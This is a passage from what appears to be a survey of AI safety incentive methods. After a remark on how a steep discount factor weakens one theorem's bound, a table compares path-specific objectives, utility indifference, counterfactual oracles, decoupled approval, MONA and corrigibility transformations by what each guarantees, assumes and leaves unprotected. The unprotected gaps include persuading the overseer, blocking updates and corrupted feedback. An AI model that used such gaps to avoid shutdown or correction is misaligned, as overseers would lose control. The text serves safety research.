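Few agents that plan ahead discount the future this steeply, with $\gamma$ below 1/9. The theorem then bounds the probability of any violation over $T$ steps by the agent's errors multiplied by several factors, including $\sum_{t<T}\gamma^{-t}$. At such values of $\gamma$, this sum exceeds 435 million after ten steps, so the bound is useful only if the errors are extremely small.

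### The guarantees compared

Farquhar and colleagues show that several older methods, including current-reward optimisation and decoupled approval, can be understood as path-specific objectives with different baselines. They point out that these methods therefore also need the protected variable to be stable, an assumption that earlier work had not acknowledged. In the table, "no incentive" means no instrumental control incentive in the model the agent optimises.

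| Method | Property proved | Main assumptions | Not promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | No incentive on the cut variable | Complete graph; right variable measured; baseline independent of the action | No influence on the variable; accurate scores; a safe outcome |
| Taylor and Olah's rule | A policy that is a best reply to itself exists | Finitely many actions; randomisation allowed | A single solution; a way to find it; a good real score |
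| Counterfactual oracle | The best answer is an honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it | The oracle cannot predict or influence the erasure; outcomes are measurable after an erasure | A forecast that stays correct after publication |
| Utility indifference | The agent shuts down when told to, and gives up no normal utility to change the chance of a press | Correctly calculated compensation | A working button; helpers that obey; no bets on the button |
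| Current-reward optimisation that ignores later changes | No incentive on the reward function | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions; rewards depend only on the state | Protection from accidents; honest observations |
| Counterfactual reward function | The only incentive on the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one | The conditions in the row above; the function carries no information about how the world will change | Harmless ways of gathering information; attention to new corrections |
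| Decoupled approval | Corrupted feedback does not favour any action on average | Corruption adds the same amount to every score | Uncorrupted feedback |
| MONA | No incentive on the states and rewards of later steps | Approval does not depend on what happens later | Protection from one-step exploits or from persuasion of the overseer |
| Corrigibility transformation | No incentive to avoid updates sent through proper channels | Refusal is free; the same action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal | No accidental blocking of updates; safety before an update arrives |
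| Prediction in a "fair world" | The average unfair effect stays within a chosen range | Correct causal model; identifiable effect | Fairness to each individual |
| Subtracting a feature from the reward | Training no longer favours the feature | Exact detector; the feature adds a separate term to the reward | Removal of the feature from the model's responses |
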